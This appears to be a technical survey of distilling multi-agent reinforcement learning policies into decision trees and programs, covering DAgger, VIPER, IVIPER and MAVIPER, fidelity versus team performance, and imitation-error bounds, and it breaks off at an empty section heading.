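# Distilling multi-agent reinforcement learning policies into decision trees and programs

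## Agent teams, decision trees and learning by imitation

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. Their actions earn rewards, which can be negative, and training adjusts their behaviour to increase the total. Researchers have used it for board and video games, robots, cyber defence and traffic light timing. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. In most recent work, the policy is a neural network with thousands to millions of parameters. Engineers can observe how such a network acts, but they cannot work out the rule by reading its parameters.

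One remedy is distillation, which means training a simpler model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of a more complex one, the teacher. Here the teacher is the trained network, and the student is typically a small decision tree or a short program. A person can go through a small enough student test by test, and a solver can prove properties of it that are very hard to prove of a network. Simplification loses some performance, and the loss is harder to estimate for a team than for a single agent, because every member may end up running a slightly worse copy of what it learned. The usefulness of the approach depends on how much performance a team loses this way and how large a tree can grow before it becomes unreadable.

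### Markov games

The usual formal model of such a team is the Markov game. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines it for N agents by a set of states, each a complete description of the situation, and a set of actions and a set of observations for every agent. A transition function P gives the probability of each next state once all agents have acted simultaneously, and a reward function determines each agent's reward. Agent i sees only a private observation oᵢ, a list of numbers that depends on the state, and its policy πᵢ turns that observation into an action aᵢ. Together, the agents' policies form the joint policy. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model but sorts the agents into teams whose members share one reward.

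In an invented example, two delivery robots approach the same narrow doorway from opposite sides. The state contains both robots' positions, speeds and loads. Each robot observes only its own and the other robot's distance to the door, and can advance, wait or reverse. The team earns 1 point for every parcel it delivers and loses 20 for a collision.

The return is the total reward over an episode, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a parcel that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return instead of 1. The value function Vᵢ(s) is the return that agent i can expect from state s if everyone follows the joint policy. The Q-function answers a slightly different question: what return to expect if the agents take some given actions now, whatever their policies would have chosen, and follow the joint policy from the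 next step on. As a formula,

Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ) = rᵢ + γ · Σ P(s, a₁, …, aₙ, s′) · Vᵢ(s′),

where n is the number of agents and the sum runs over all possible next states s′. This is the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the joint action leads. Both functions belong to one particular joint policy. If a clumsier policy takes over the second robot, the first robot's "advance" has a different Q-value in the very same state.

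The trees in Milani and colleagues' work, like the networks they imitate, have no memory and choose each action from the latest observation alone. This simplification affects everything built on the set-up. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, warns that such policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the whole history of observations, and that they do well only where the history adds little.

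Training a team is also harder than training one agent because the agents learn at the same time. As the second robot learns, its behaviour changes, so the first robot's environment keeps changing for no reason it can see. The common solution is centralised training with decentralised execution, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the dominant paradigm for cooperative teams. During training, the algorithm can use anything available in the simulator. After deployment, each agent has only its own observation and any messages the designers allow.

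Many of these methods rely on a centralised critic, a second network that learns the Q-function from the observations and actions of all agents. In the basic loop that Amato describes, every agent acts on its own information, and the critic predicts the return of the joint action. After the team receives its reward and reaches the next step, the critic predicts again, and training compares the old prediction with the reward plus the discounted new prediction. The difference is used to correct the critic, and each policy shifts towards actions that the critic rates more highly. Although the critic uses information from all agents, it estimates the value of their separate policies. MADDPG, the 2017 algorithm that helped to popularise centralised critics and that Milani and colleagues used to train their teachers, is no longer widely used, according to Amato, but centralised critics are very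 common.

The critic is not used at deployment, but it is worth keeping for distillation because it estimates the value of each action in each situation. VIPER, the algorithm behind most of the work on teams, needs these estimates.

### Trees and programs as policies

A decision tree sorts observations by a series of yes-or-no tests. Each inner node compares one feature of the observation with a fixed threshold, and each leaf holds an action. For one of the two robots, a small tree might look like this:

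```
other robot's distance to door ≤ 3 m?
├── no:   advance
└── yes:  own distance to door ≤ 1 m?
          ├── yes:  advance
          └── no:   wait
```

This tree has two tests and three leaves. Its depth, the largest number of tests on any path from the root to a leaf, is 2. A tree of depth d has at most 2^d leaves, so the depth limit of 6 that Milani and colleagues set for readability allows up to 64 leaves and 63 tests. Some papers instead count nodes, which include both tests and leaves, so a binary tree with 31 nodes has 15 tests and 16 leaves.

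The standard way to grow a tree from labelled examples is CART, an algorithm from 1984. It tries the available features and thresholds, keeps the split that leaves the two groups most uniform in their labels, and repeats the search inside each group until it reaches a size limit or has nothing left to separate. CART never revises an earlier split. This makes it fast, but misleading training data can lead it to choose its first splits badly, and those are the most valuable ones.

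The robot's tree has a flaw that no choice of thresholds fully cures. The sensible rule is "go first if you are nearer", and that rule compares two features with each other, while every test in the tree compares one feature with a constant. A larger tree can approximate the rule with a staircase of thresholds. A program can state it directly:

```
if own_distance < other_distance:
    advance
elif own_distance == other_distance and robot_number == 1:
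    advance
else:
    wait
```

Programs can also do arithmetic, or carry a variable over from one step to the next and so have some memory. But they are harder to find than trees, because there is no equivalent of CART for arbitrary programs and the space of candidates to search is very large. Ordered lists of if-then rules fall somewhere between trees and programs. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) uses such lists as students and writes them in the logic-programming language Prolog.

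### Explaining a network or replacing it

Such students are used for two different purposes, and the word "surrogate" covers both. In one, the network still chooses the actions and the student only helps people understand it. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. It distils an agent's observed behaviour into a decision tree, finds the path from root to leaf that applies in the current state, and passes the tests on that path to a language model, which turns them into a plain-language explanation.

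Their search-and-rescue example has an engineer that clears rubble and a medic that treats victims. An engineer heading east might be exploring or might be on its way to some rubble. If the tree's path contains only tests for unexplored rooms, exploring is the better guess. A domain expert checked the explanations by hand in 20 such ambiguous states, using agents that put exploration first. The language model named the right strategy in 90% of cases when the prompt included the tree's path, and in none when it included a raw sequence of states and actions instead. The researchers knew the right answers because these agents followed hand-written rules, so the result is weaker evidence about networks, whose reasons are unknown. Zhang and colleagues also caution that a tree does not explicitly model causes. Its tests fit the behaviour, but the network may have chosen the same action in a different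 way.

The other purpose is to replace the network with the student. Milani and colleagues say they intend to deploy their trees, and Chen and colleagues have traffic lights in mind, where operators might accept a readable controller but refuse a neural one. A mistake in a deployed tree can send cars into a junction, which is more serious than misleading someone who reads an explanatory tree. The main advantage of deploying the tree is that engineers can read the actual rules in force, without a separate network that might behave differently.

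### Why copying the teacher's own episodes fails

Fitting a tree to a recording of the teacher, with observations as inputs and the teacher's actions as labels, is the obvious way to train a student, but it works poorly because the recording contains only situations the teacher got into. The student eventually makes a small error and reaches a slightly different situation, for which it has no examples. It then makes a worse error and moves even further from the data. This problem also affects students that aren't trees.

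*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how much a student's errors can compound. If the student errs with probability ε on the teacher's states, episodes last T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1, the student's total cost can exceed the teacher's by as much as T²ε. One factor of T counts the steps at which a first error can occur, and the other counts the steps it can affect. For a 25-step episode and a 2% error rate, the bound is 12.5, half of the worst possible cost, whereas errors that did not compound would add 0.5. Some problems reach this quadratic growth, so a better proof could not remove it.

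In their racing-game experiment, a human steered a kart round a track that floats in space, and a simple linear controller learned from the recordings. Training on more laps did not make the controller fall off less often. The laps were nearly all alike, and none showed the driver recovering from a bad position. In a Super Mario game, the teacher was a near-optimal planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The student sometimes got stuck against one because no example covered that position.

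The same paper's remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The teacher plays the first episodes, and the algorithm trains a student on them. From then on the student plays, and the teacher supplies the action it would have taken in each state the student visits, without necessarily taking control. The algorithm adds these relabelled states to all the earlier data, trains a new student on the whole collection, and lets that student play next. After some rounds, the data cover the states that students actually reach, including the bad ones. With about 1,000 examples per lap, DAgger produced a kart driver that no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds, while SMILe, an earlier iterative method, produced one that still fell off about twice a lap after 20. A neural teacher suits this scheme better than a human one because it can label any number of unusual states with only some extra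 computing time.

Ross and colleagues also prove a bound for DAgger, in which the extra cost is roughly uTε. Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the episode. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the episode, u is of the order of T and the bound again grows with T². A tree with few leaves is bound to make some errors, so it matters a great deal whether they fall in states where recovery is easy, but the basic form of DAgger counts all errors equally.

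### VIPER

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, took up this weakness. Their algorithm VIPER is DAgger for decision trees with one addition, a weight that makes the tree concentrate on critical states, the states in which the choice of action makes a large difference to the return. It treats a single agent and repeats the following cycle:

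1. The latest student plays a number of episodes. In the first round the teacher plays instead.
2. The teacher labels every visited state with the action that it would have chosen.
3. The labelled states join the data from all earlier rounds.
4. The algorithm draws a new training set from this collection, picking each state with a probability proportional to V(s) − min Q(s, a), where the minimum runs over all actions a, and V and Q are the teacher's.
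5. CART fits a tree to the drawn set, and this tree is the next student.

After the last round VIPER tests all the trees it has grown and returns the best one.

The weight in step 4 is the gap between doing what the teacher would do and doing the worst thing available. In the doorway example, with the other robot counted as part of the environment, invented Q-values for two states might be these:

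| State | Advance | Wait | Reverse | V(s) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor empty | 8 | 7.5 | 7 | 8 | 8 − 7 = 1 |
| Other robot in the doorway | −13 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 − (−13) = 20 |

Suppose that 95 of 100 recorded states are of the first kind and 5 are of the second. A tree with no tests, which always advances, agrees with the teacher on 95% of the data but crashes every time it meets the other robot in the doorway. In resampling, the five doorway states have a combined weight of 100 and the rest have 95, so the doorway states make up about 51% of the expected training set. Always advancing is now wrong on about half of that set, so CART will first test whether the doorway is free.

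The formula has a theoretical justification as well as an intuitive one. If the student chooses the action in s and the teacher takes over from then on, the return lost is V(s) minus the Q-value of the student's action. Bastani and colleagues show that these losses, summed over the states the student itself visits, equal exactly the return by which it falls short of the teacher. This sum would be the ideal quantity to minimise, but it is awkward to optimise because it depends on the student's own choice in each state. VIPER therefore assumes that the student takes the worst action wherever it disagrees with the teacher, which is sometimes much too pessimistic. If the Q-values in a state are 8, 8 and −12, the state gets weight 20, and a student that picks the other action worth 8 is treated as having made a grave error although it has lost nothing.

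The proof that this weighting beats plain DAgger requires a convex loss, which decision trees do not have, so for trees VIPER is a well-motivated heuristic. When the teacher has no Q-function, VIPER instead uses the logarithm of the probability that the teacher gives to each action. This is a reasonable substitute as long as the teacher's action probabilities are most uneven in the states where the choice of action matters most.

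VIPER's results made it the starting point for later work:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's return | Teacher's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong, from 7 numbers instead of pixels | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three returns are the highest possible. On Atari Pong, VIPER scored 20 out of 21 points with 127 nodes and needed six times as many for a perfect score. DAgger without the weights needed 7,967 nodes, about ten times as many as VIPER needed for the same perfect score.

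Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that software could verify, even if few people would want to read one with 769 nodes. For the simplified Pong, they ran a solver on the 31-node tree and found a flaw that had not shown up in 50 test games. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could oscillate and let it through. They added one test at the top of the tree, ran the solver again and proved that the controller never loses. A comparable repair to a neural network would have required more training and would not have produced a proof.

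The multi-agent versions of VIPER keep its training cycle but change which policies play, whose Q-values they use and how they grow the trees. IVIPER grows each agent's tree separately, MAVIPER grows the trees together, and HYDRAVIPER draws one shared training set for a whole team.

### Agreement with the teacher and performance

Fidelity is the share of observations on which student and teacher choose the same action. Performance is the return that the student earns when it runs on its own. Fidelity is easier to measure because it needs only recorded states and no simulator. A student that always agrees with a deterministic teacher earns the same return as the teacher, but partial agreement is a less reliable guide to performance.

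*From Black Box to Executable Logic* bounds how much return a student can lose by imitating its teacher imperfectly. If the student disagrees with a deterministic teacher on a share ε of the states that the teacher visits, it loses at most 2Rε/(1 − γ)² in return, where R is the largest possible reward. If rewards lie between −R and R, no two policies can differ by more than 2R/(1 − γ), so the bound adds information only when ε is smaller than 1 − γ. For the common choice γ = 0.99, that means a fidelity above 99%. A tree of depth 3 or 4 that imitates a complicated network will usually fall far below that.

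At lower levels of fidelity, a student that matches the teacher more often can earn less reward, as Bastani and colleagues show with a constructed example. States lie in a row. The teacher walks left and, one step before the left end, turns down to collect a reward of T. One student always goes left, so it matches the teacher everywhere except at the turn and earns nothing. Another always goes right, disagrees with the teacher at almost every step, and finds a reward only slightly below T at the right end. With T = 30, the first student disagrees with the teacher on about one step in 30 and the second on 29, so choosing by fidelity would select the student that earns nothing.

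Milder versions appear in ordinary experiments. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) takes a controller that balances a pendulum with finely graded forces and distils it into a tree that can apply only a limited set of force levels. The tree is a visibly crude copy, since its output jumps back and forth where the teacher's is smooth, but it kept the pendulum up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes.

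A student can outscore its teacher. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a tree that reconfigures an electricity grid reached a mean reward of 5,584 over 100 test episodes, against 4,530 for its neural teacher. The tree completed the full three weeks of simulated operation in 59 episodes, and the teacher in 37. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reports a tree that lands a simulated spacecraft with a mean reward of 233, against the teacher's 149. Teachers are rarely optimal, so a student gains whenever it happens to take an action with a higher Q-value than the teacher's choice. A tree also always chooses the same action for the same observation, whereas many neural policies sample their actions from a distribution. Removing that randomness can help or hurt.

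Such gains are not reliable. In the same set of tests on tree pruning, the half-cheetah tree scored 5,023 and its teacher 8,898, a loss of 44%. VIPER's half-cheetah tree had lost only 4%, but it was much larger and its teacher was less than half as good, so there was less performance to lose. Control of a body with many joints seems hard to compress into a few thresholds, and the shortfall is larger when the teacher is strong.

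A tree meant to explain a network should be judged by its fidelity to that network. If the tree outscores its teacher, it is a poor guide to the teacher in the states where it does better. When the tree replaces the network, only the return matters. Milani and colleagues therefore divide the score with trees by the score with the original networks, and they note that this ratio can exceed 1 because it compares performance rather than similarity. With one agent, calculating the ratio only requires running the student and the teacher and dividing their scores. With several agents, the result also depends on whether the other agents are still running their networks or have been replaced by trees.

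## Why trees that copy each agent well can fail as a team

Suppose two robots have to cover two targets, A and B, and the team succeeds only when they go to different ones. Both robots see the same number x, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. Under the teachers' policies, robot 1 goes to A when x is at most 5 and to B when it is larger, and robot 2 does the opposite, so the team always succeeds.

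Now each robot gets a tree with a single test, and each tree has its threshold one place off. A tree that cuts at 4 picks the wrong target only at x = 5, and a tree that cuts at 6 picks the wrong one only at x = 6. Either way the tree agrees with its teacher on nine values out of ten, so its fidelity is 90%. How often the team succeeds depends on where the mistakes fall:

| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Values of x at which both go to the same target | Success |
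|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, cuts at 5 | Teacher, cuts at 5 | None | 100% |
| Tree, cuts at 4 | Teacher, cuts at 5 | 5 | 90% |
| Tree, cuts at 4 | Tree, cuts at 6 | 5 and 6 | 80% |
| Tree, cuts at 4 | Tree, cuts at 4 | None | 100% |

When both trees cut at 4, both are wrong about x = 5, but the robots swap targets there and still cover both. Testing one tree at a time, paired with a teacher, does not distinguish this team from the one that fails a fifth of the time, because every tree in both teams scores 90%.

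Mistakes that differ cause failures when agents must divide the work, but shared mistakes cause them when one agent is the other's backup. Suppose instead that both teachers go to A when x is at most 5 and to B when it is higher, and that the team succeeds if at least one robot is at the right target. Replacing one robot's teacher with a tree does not lower the success rate, because the other robot is always in the right place. Two trees that switch from A to B at different thresholds, 4 and 6, also succeed every time. If both trees switch at 4, however, both robots go to the wrong target at x = 5, and the team succeeds 90% of the time.

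### Individual and joint performance ratios

Milani and colleagues therefore measure performance in two ways. U is the performance of team Z, π* denotes the teachers' policies, and π̂ denotes the students' policies. The subscript −i means all agents except i, and −Z means all agents outside the team.

Individual performance ratio of agent i = U(π̂ᵢ, π*₋ᵢ) / U(π*)

Joint performance ratio of team Z = U(π̂_Z, π*₋Z) / U(π*)

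For the individual ratio, one agent runs its tree and everyone else keeps a network. For the joint ratio, the whole team runs trees and any opponents keep their networks. In the covering task, both individual ratios are 0.9, and the joint ratio is 0.8 or 1.0 depending on the thresholds. In the backup task, both individual ratios are 1.0, but the joint ratio can be 0.9. An individual ratio includes any help from teammates that still run networks, which an all-tree team doesn't have.

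The two ratios are most useful together. If one agent's individual ratio is low, its tree is probably too small or badly trained. If all the individual ratios are high but the joint ratio is low, the trees coordinate poorly, and adding a few leaves to each may not fix this. Both ratios are meaningful only when scores are positive and higher is better. If the teachers score −10 and the trees −20, the ratio is 2, even though the trees did worse.

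*Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (2026) makes the same distinction in theory for mean-field games, which model very large populations where each agent responds to the overall distribution of the others. It separately analyses the whole population adopting an imitated policy and a single agent adopting it while the rest keep the expert policy.

### Three sources of loss

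A team of trees can lose performance because the agents' actions are mismatched, because the team enters states that only a team of students reaches, and because the Q-values are calculated as if the teammates were still teachers.

In the covering task, the robots fail because their actions don't match, even though the teachers see the same values of x and each robot's action would be fine with a suitable partner. An algorithm that grows each tree separately cannot prevent this, because it trains each tree without regard to the other's thresholds. Milani and colleagues find the problem most apparent when the trees must be shallow, which is also when people can read them.

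The problem of new states arises even with DAgger, which adds the states that a student's own mistakes lead to. If teachers control the other agents while the algorithm collects these states, they compensate for the student's mistakes. Suppose the two delivery robots are at the narrow doorway, and robot 1's tree advances when it should wait. If a teacher controls robot 2, it reverses at once, and the data show a near miss followed by a recovery. If robot 2 also runs a tree and that tree fails to reverse, the robots end up nose to nose in the doorway, a state for which neither tree has any training examples. Such states enter the data only if all the trees act together during collection. MAVIPER collects its data this way, while IVIPER always runs one tree with teachers controlling the other agents.

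The Q-values cause a less visible loss. Suppose that robot 1 is at the door, robot 2 is approaching, and robot 2's teacher always gives way. Robot 1's teacher might have Q-values of 8 for advancing, 7 for waiting and 6 for reversing. VIPER labels this state "advance" and gives it a weight of only 8 − 6 = 2. Now robot 2 runs a tree that fails to give way one time in ten, and the collision that follows brings the return down to −13. Advancing is now worth

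0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−13) = 5.9.

If the other two values stay as they were, the teacher's choice is now the worst of the three, and a tree that copies it perfectly picks an action whose value is 1.1 lower than that of waiting. More data would not help, because the label is wrong for the new team. Both of Milani and colleagues' algorithms take their weights from the teachers' Q-values. Getting correct values would require training a new critic on episodes played by the trees, and that critic would be out of date as soon as the trees changed.

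### How errors add up over agents and steps

If each of N trees disagrees with its teacher on a share e of observations, and the disagreements are independent, all N trees match their teachers at a given moment with probability (1 − e)^N. For seven agents at 95% fidelity (e = 0.05), this is 0.95⁷, or about 0.70. For all seven trees to match their teachers 95% of the time, each would need a fidelity of about 99.3%.

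The assumption that the trees make mistakes independently is often a poor one. Without it, the share of moments at which every tree matches its agent can be anywhere from 1 − Ne, if no two mistakes ever coincide, to 1 − e, if they always do. For the seven agents, the range is 65% to 95%.

Errors also accumulate over the steps of an episode. With e = 5% and independence across both agents and steps, the probability that every tree matches its teacher throughout is:

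| | 1 agent | 3 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 95% | 86% | 70% |
| 25 steps | 28% | 2% | 0.01% |

Teams of trees usually perform far better than these figures imply, because most mismatches do little harm and they tend to come in runs. A tree is most likely to be wrong when the observation is near one of its thresholds, and an observation near a threshold at one step will often be near it at the next. When mismatches cluster like this, the same number of them spoils fewer episodes. The expected number of mismatches in an episode of T steps is N × e × T whether or not they are independent, which gives 8.75 for seven agents over 25 steps. This assumes that the team stays in states like those used to measure fidelity, which it may not do after a serious mistake.

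Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, give a worst-case bound on what the mismatches cost. Their measure of error, ε, takes the states that the teachers visit and averages the distance between the student's and the teacher's action probabilities, and then uses the agent for which this average is largest. For policies that always choose one action, the distance is 0 where they agree and 2 where they differ, so ε is twice the mismatch rate e. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, no agent's return falls by more than

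n · ε / (1 − γ)²,

where n is the number of agents. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) acts as the effective length of an episode, so its square corresponds to the T² in Ross and colleagues' bound for a single student. The factor n appears because any of the agents can make a mistake.

The loss in the covering task equals this bound. Let success earn 1 and failure −1, and set γ to 0 because the robots decide only once. The teachers earn 1 on average. The trees that cut at 4 and 6 earn 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so they lose 0.4, which is 2 × 0.2. A better proof therefore could not improve the formula in general. But the bound quickly stops being informative in longer tasks, because n × e must be below 1 − γ for it to be useful. With γ = 0.99, a single tree needs a fidelity above 99%, and every tree in a team of seven needs more than 99.86%.

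Checking that the trees bring the team into the same states as the teachers is not enough. Bergerault and colleagues construct a cooperative game with two players and three states in which both teams visit each state a third of the time. The teachers earn an average of ⅔ per step, while the other team, in which one player always takes the wrong action, loses 1 per step.

### When someone may deviate

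All of this supposes that every agent in the team sticks to its student policy. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, asked what happens when one of them does not. Their model has a mediator, such as a navigation app, that sees the full state and privately recommends an action to each agent. The app learns from the recommendations of an expert mediator, perhaps its own earlier version. If Jᵢ is the return of agent i, the natural measure of success is the value gap:

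value gap = largest difference, over all agents i, between Jᵢ when everyone follows the expert and Jᵢ when everyone follows the copy.

But a driver may ignore a recommendation and take another road. A mediator's regret is the most any one agent could gain by deviating while the rest follow their recommendations. The regret gap is the copy's regret minus the expert's.

Tang and colleagues show that the value gap behaves much as it does for a single agent. Copying the recorded joint actions with error ε gives a value gap of at most order εH², where H is the number of steps. The regret gap is much harder to control. In one of their games, the copy matches the expert perfectly in every state the expert visits, yet its regret gap grows in proportion to H, because one agent can deviate into a state absent from the recordings, where the copy's recommendation is arbitrary. Learning a low-regret copy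 therefore requires information about what the expert would have recommended in states that its own recommendations never lead to.

The value gap is the right measure for a cooperative team in which every robot runs its tree, because no robot deviates. It makes the same comparison as the joint performance ratio, but by subtracting instead of dividing. Regret matters when robots running the trees defend against an attacker or share a junction with human drivers, and when engineers later retrain one robot and leave the others with their trees.

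*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-state game in which an opponent can exploit a copy. Player 2 alone decides whether the game moves to a state worth nothing or to one where the players face each other in a guessing game. Player 1 wins the guessing game by 1 on average if it plays well, so player 2 never goes there against the teacher, and the recordings contain no play from that state. A copy of player 1 therefore has no examples to follow there, and player 2 can profit from moving to the guessing game, which would have been a mistake against the teacher. Tests against the original player 2 would never uncover this weakness, because that player never makes the move.

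The paper also proves that the amount of recorded data needed to get within ε of a Nash equilibrium grows at least as fast as C/ε². In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own policy. The coefficient C measures how much more often certain deviating opponents visit a state than that state appears in the recordings. If such an opponent can reach a state missing from the recordings, C is infinite, and in the worst case no amount of data is enough.

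### Asking the teacher

Distillation can get round this obstacle because a neural teacher can label any state, but the algorithm still has to find the states that matter. Tang and colleagues' algorithm BLADES extends DAgger by having every agent try every possible deviation in each round and recording the actions the expert would have recommended along the way. If the copy's error on all these states is at most ε, the regret gap is of the order of εuH, where u bounds how much a single wrong step can reduce the return. However, the number of possible deviations grows exponentially with the number of states, so BLADES is only practical for very small games.

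*Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) replaces the exhaustive search with a trained opponent. Its algorithm, MURMAIL, uses reinforcement learning to train an opponent that is rewarded when the student and teacher disagree. This opponent steers the game towards states where the student copies poorly, and the algorithm queries the teacher there. In the experiments, plain copying failed when the recordings left out important states, whereas MURMAIL kept getting closer to equilibrium. The number of queries needed to guarantee a gap to equilibrium of at most ε grows with 1/ε⁸, so halving ε takes 256 times as many. When the recordings covered the important states, plain copying could need less data than MURMAIL.

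MAIL-WARM, the algorithm in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, reduces the growth in queries to 1/ε², so halving the gap takes four times as many queries. It starts with a warm-up phase that learns how to reach each state. The principle behind MURMAIL would be easy to try with trees, since it only changes which policies play during data collection, but MURMAIL's guarantee would no longer hold.

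### Which guarantees apply to small trees

The proofs for MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM assume a student that can store separate action probabilities for every state. A small tree cannot do this because it must give the same action to all observations that reach the same leaf.

*Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such students. It describes states and actions by a limited number of features, so the student can apply what it learned in one state to others with similar features. The recordings therefore need to cover only the relevant features, not every state. In the paper's extreme case, all states and actions have the same features, so coverage is perfect but the student can no longer tell good actions from bad ones. A tree with few leaves faces a similar trade-off, because large leaves generalise well but cannot represent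 a complicated teacher's policy.

The main assumptions behind the results compare as follows:

| Result | Main assumptions | Does it cover small trees? |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on the value gap, Bergerault and colleagues | Bounded rewards, and an error measured on the teachers' states | Yes, with whatever error the trees have |
| BLADES, Tang and colleagues | An expert that answers queries, one deviating agent at a time, limited cost of a single wrong step | The regret bound does, but the training guarantee needs a convex loss |
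| MURMAIL, Freihaut and colleagues | Finitely many states, expert in equilibrium (main proof for two players with opposed rewards) | No |
| MAIL-WARM, Freihaut and colleagues | Two players with opposed rewards, finitely many states, expert in equilibrium | No |
| Copying with features, Viano and colleagues | Rewards and transitions linear in the features, which can nearly express the expert | No, since the proof is for a different class of policies |

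The value bound applies even to trees that read only a private observation. The observation depends on the state, so the tree's action is still a function of the state.

Bergerault and colleagues also bound how much a player could gain by deviating from the copied policies, but only under a further condition. In the simplest case that meets it, each teacher's policy is the best choice whatever the others do, and the possible gain is at most 2nε/(1 − γ)². This bound also holds for small trees. Few tasks that call for teamwork fit this case. In the covering task, for example, robot 1's best target depends entirely on where robot 2 goes.

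For other games they add a term δ(ε), which measures how far an agent's best policy can move when its teammates' policies change by ε. This term isn't guaranteed to be small. In the doorway example, robot 1's best action changed from advancing to waiting when robot 2 failed one time in ten, and Bergerault and colleagues construct games in which an arbitrarily small change can shift the best policy this much. The bound is therefore weakest in tasks where agents must adapt closely to one another.

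Where these results cover trees, they take the imitation error as given, without establishing how small an error a tree with 16 leaves can reach. That depends on the teacher and on the features the tree can test. RGMDT instead bounds how much return trees of limited size lose.

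## IVIPER and MAVIPER: trees grown separately and trees grown together

IVIPER and MAVIPER have no bound of this kind, and the evidence for them is experimental. Milani and colleagues built both on VIPER's training cycle. Each algorithm needs a trained teacher and a Q-function for every agent, and returns one tree per agent.

### IVIPER

IVIPER deals with one agent at a time. For agent i, it works as follows:

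1. Start with an empty data set Dᵢ and use agent i's teacher as the first student.
2. Let agent i's latest student play K episodes while teachers control everyone else.
3. In every state visited, record the observations of all agents and the action that each teacher chooses there. Add these records to Dᵢ.
4. Draw a training set from Dᵢ, picking each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
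5. Fit a tree to the drawn set, with agent i's own observation as input and its teacher's action as label. This tree is the next student.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there are M trees. Test each one alongside the other agents' teachers and keep the best.

The weight in step 4 is

wᵢ(x) = Vᵢ(x) − min Qᵢ(x, aᵢ, a*₋ᵢ),

where x stands for the observations of all agents, a*₋ᵢ for the actions of the other agents' teachers, and the minimum runs over agent i's own actions aᵢ. This is VIPER's weight with the other agents' actions filled in, since a centralised critic cannot produce a value without them. It is also the reason why step 3 records everyone's observations, even though the tree will only ever see one agent's. If the teachers' Q-functions take just one agent's observation and action, IVIPER needs only those, and the weight is the same as in VIPER.

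Because the teachers never change, the other agents are in effect a fixed part of the environment, and IVIPER can train all the trees in parallel. Milani and colleagues consider IVIPER suitable when only one agent needs a readable policy or when the agents don't need to coordinate. It is a problem for teams that do need to coordinate, because no two trees act in the same episode until deployment. Even the final test in step 6 selects the tree that works best with teachers, which may not be the one that works best with other trees.

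### MAVIPER's data and weights

MAVIPER handles the whole team in one loop:

1. Start with a single empty data set D and use all the teachers as the first students.
2. Let the latest students of all agents play K episodes together.
3. Have every teacher label the states visited, and add the results to D.
4. For each agent i, draw a separate training set Dᵢ from D, using agent i's weights.
5. Grow all the trees together from these sets.
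6. After M rounds, return the set of trees that performed best as a team.

Step 2 supplies the states that only a team of trees gets into, and step 6 judges trees from the same round together. The weight changes as well. IVIPER assumes that the other agents do what their teachers would do, whereas MAVIPER averages over everything they could do:

wᵢ(x) = average over a₋ᵢ of [ Qᵢ(x, aᵢ*, a₋ᵢ) − min Qᵢ(x, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ].

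Here aᵢ* is the action of agent i's teacher, and a₋ᵢ runs through all joint actions of the other agents. Two invented states at the doorway show the effect. In both, robot 2's teacher would reverse, and robot 1's Q-values depend on what robot 2 actually does:

| Robot 1's teacher | Robot 2's action | Q(advance) | Q(wait) | Q(reverse) | Teacher's action minus worst action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
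| Advances | Waits or reverses | 8 | 7 | 6 | 8 − 6 = 2 |
| Advances | Advances | −13 | 7 | 6 | −13 − (−13) = 0 |
| Waits | Waits or reverses | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 − 6 = 1 |
| Waits | Advances | −13 | 7 | 6 | 7 − (−13) = 20 |

IVIPER assigns a weight of 2 to the state in which robot 1 should advance and a weight of 1 to the state in which it should wait. MAVIPER assigns them weights of (2 + 2 + 0)/3 ≈ 1.3 and (1 + 1 + 20)/3 ≈ 7.3, respectively. MAVIPER gives the second state more weight because whether robot 1 waits there matters a great deal when its partner is unreliable, even though it hardly matters when the partner is reliable.

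Zhang (2024), in *Advancing Sample Efficiency and Explainability in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explains the new weight by saying that agents should focus on states where a good joint action can make a difference. The formula is narrower, because it varies only agent i's action and averages over the other agents' actions. In the state where the teacher advances, a mistake by robot 2 would make advancing the worst available action, and the weight goes down. Lowering it is reasonable, since copying the teacher more faithfully wouldn't help there, but the label is still "advance". The average also counts every joint action equally. If two teammates have five actions each, it covers 25 combinations, including ones that neither the teachers nor the trees would ever produce.

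When there are opponents, MAVIPER grows trees together only within a team and averages over the actions of agents outside that team.

### Growing the trees one level at a time

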